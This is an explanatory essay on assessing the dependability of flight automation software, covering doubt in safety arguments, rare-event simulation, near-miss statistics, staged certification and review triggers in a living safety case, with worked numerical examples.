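The doubt that remains can matter far more than the claimed failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, express the worst-case risk on the next flight like this:

risk ≤ (confidence in the claim × claimed rate) + (doubt × worst plausible rate if the claim is wrong)

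Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, but accepts that it could be as high as one in 1,000 if the argument contains a mistake. The overall bound is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Bishop and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong a safety assessment can be.

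Strigini (2025) suggests adding a backup claim that would still hold if the main one failed. Suppose a separate run-time monitor in the example makes the assessor 90% confident that the risk is no more than one in 100,000 even if the main argument is wrong. The bound then falls to about one in a million. A manufacturer may therefore gain more from a modest second argument than from further work on the first, provided the same mistake could not undermine both.

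### Simulation weighted towards rare events

Simulated flights are easy to run in large numbers, but most are uneventful. Engineers can make dangerous conditions much more common in the simulator than in reality and then correct the result for this, a technique called importance sampling.

Suppose a combination of icing and sensor failure occurs once in 10 million flights, and the automation crashes in 1% of those cases. An ordinary simulation would produce about one such crash per billion flights. If the engineers instead put the combination into every run, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 crashes. They would then multiply the 1% crash rate by one in 10 million to get the risk per flight, which is one in a billion.

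The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how often the combination occurs. If it actually happens once in a million flights, the risk is ten times higher than calculated. The more serious danger is that the simulator omits the decisive fault. Simulating only single data spikes would never have revealed the flaw in the A330's filter that led to injuries on Qantas flight 72, however many flights were simulated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator omits a fault that causes one crash in a million flights. That possibility alone adds one crash in 100 million flights to the expected risk, ten times the figure the simulation was meant to support.

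Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judged whether each result was correct limited the confidence those tests could provide.

Faster testing helps some functions more than others. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.3 years, while one that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. A function that chooses a diversion airport once per flight is therefore a much better candidate for mass testing than one that constantly moves the elevators, as long as someone can define a correct choice.

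### Counting near misses

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they provide information sooner. Suppose pilots have 100 near misses of a certain kind, such as flying dangerously slowly, for every accident. A limit of one accident in 10 million hours then corresponds to a limit of one near miss in 100,000 hours. Testing the near-miss limit requires 300,000 hours without a near miss. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly those hours in about five weeks, while testing the accident limit directly would take it ten years.

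This assumes that near misses lead to accidents as often with automation as without it. Automation might have fewer near misses but recover from them less well. If one in 10 ended in an accident instead of one in 100, the estimated accident rate would be ten times too low. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the link between such early indicators and actual accidents as a major concern for self-driving cars. Near misses are therefore better for finding problems than for proving that accidents are rare.

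The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied monitors that decide whether to intervene. If the log shows that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make the software look safer than it is. They describe logs that include the software version, the mode, the conditions and the data the monitor received.

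Even a full log may not show whether an intervention was necessary. If the automation pulls up and the aircraft stays safe, it might have stayed safe anyway. Analysts have to simulate the flight without the intervention, and the result depends on their model.

### Approving wider use in stages

A regulator does not need evidence about an aircraft type's whole service life before approving it for passengers. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) suggests thinking of approval as covering the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in that time, that experience becomes evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

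Rushby estimates that an aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 before certification. If confidence starts at 90% or more, the conservative prediction stays well above the starting confidence as long as completed flights make up more than a tenth of the total. By that rule, 1,000 test flights would support a total of 10,000, and five tenfold steps from 1,000 would reach 100 million.

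These steps are large. The upper limit on the chance of a failure in the first step is about 7%, which is uncomfortable for an airliner even though the actual chance may be lower. If the regulator only doubled the total at each step, the limit for the first would be 2.6%. Smaller steps give engineers more chances to notice a minor failure and stop before many people are exposed, though they do not make faulty software safer.

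Fleet size matters as well as elapsed time. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2022 that, with about 92% starting confidence, a year without a mishap supports 95% confidence in about five more years if the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing, the same record supports that confidence for only about 17 months, because each future month includes more flying.

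All of this assumes that the system and its use stay the same. If an airline starts flying a new route with more icing, its record from milder routes is less relevant. A software update can make the earlier record irrelevant. If a fleet flies 3 million hours a year and gets new flight control software every year, a single version's record can never show a rate below one in a million per hour.

Discarding all earlier experience after a small change seems wasteful. Salako and Muhammad describe research on carrying some of it over when there is good reason to think the change is an improvement. Deciding what counts as good reason is hard, since Airbus also intended its L104 software for the A320 to improve safety. The manufacturer should have to show which parts of the old record still apply and why the change could not have affected the rest of the system.

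### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case should list in advance which findings from service will trigger a review and who has to respond. For the autopilot argument, the list might look like this:

| Finding from service | Claim to review | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The system missed a fault, or several sensors were wrong together | 2.1 | The manufacturer looks for the cause and checks other aircraft |
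| A fault took longer to detect than the time budget allowed | 2.2 | The manufacturer recalculates the budget and changes the design if necessary |
| The autopilot disconnects without good reason more often than assumed | 2.3 | The manufacturer investigates, and airlines warn their pilots |
| Pilots misread a mode or respond later than they did in trials | 3.2 and 3.3 | The airline reviews training, and the manufacturer reviews the displays |
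| Aircraft are flying in conditions that the tests did not cover | 4 | The airline restricts those flights until the manufacturer has evidence for them |

For common events, a set number of occurrences can trigger a review. If the safety case assumes one unnecessary disconnection per 10,000 hours, the expected number in 30,000 hours is three. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for a review.

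If a failure should never happen in the life of the fleet, one event is enough to cast doubt on the safety argument. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the risk of a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight, and gives a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is one in 100,000. If the system causes one accident in the first 100,000 flights, the probability that the argument was wrong rises from 1% to 97%. The manufacturer should then have to show why the aircraft is still safe to fly, and the regulator should not wait for proof that it is dangerous.

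One person at the manufacturer should own the safety case, with the authority to start a review and recommend restrictions. Airlines have to supply the flight data and pilots' reports, because the manufacturer cannot see most flights. The regulator needs the power to act when the manufacturer is reluctant. In the United States, the FAA can issue Airworthiness Directives, which require airlines to correct or work around a known fault. It can also ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems.

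Rushby cites a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This is reassuring when a fault first appears as a minor incident, but it is a poor reason to keep flying after a fatal accident whose cause could recur, as it did on the 737 MAX.
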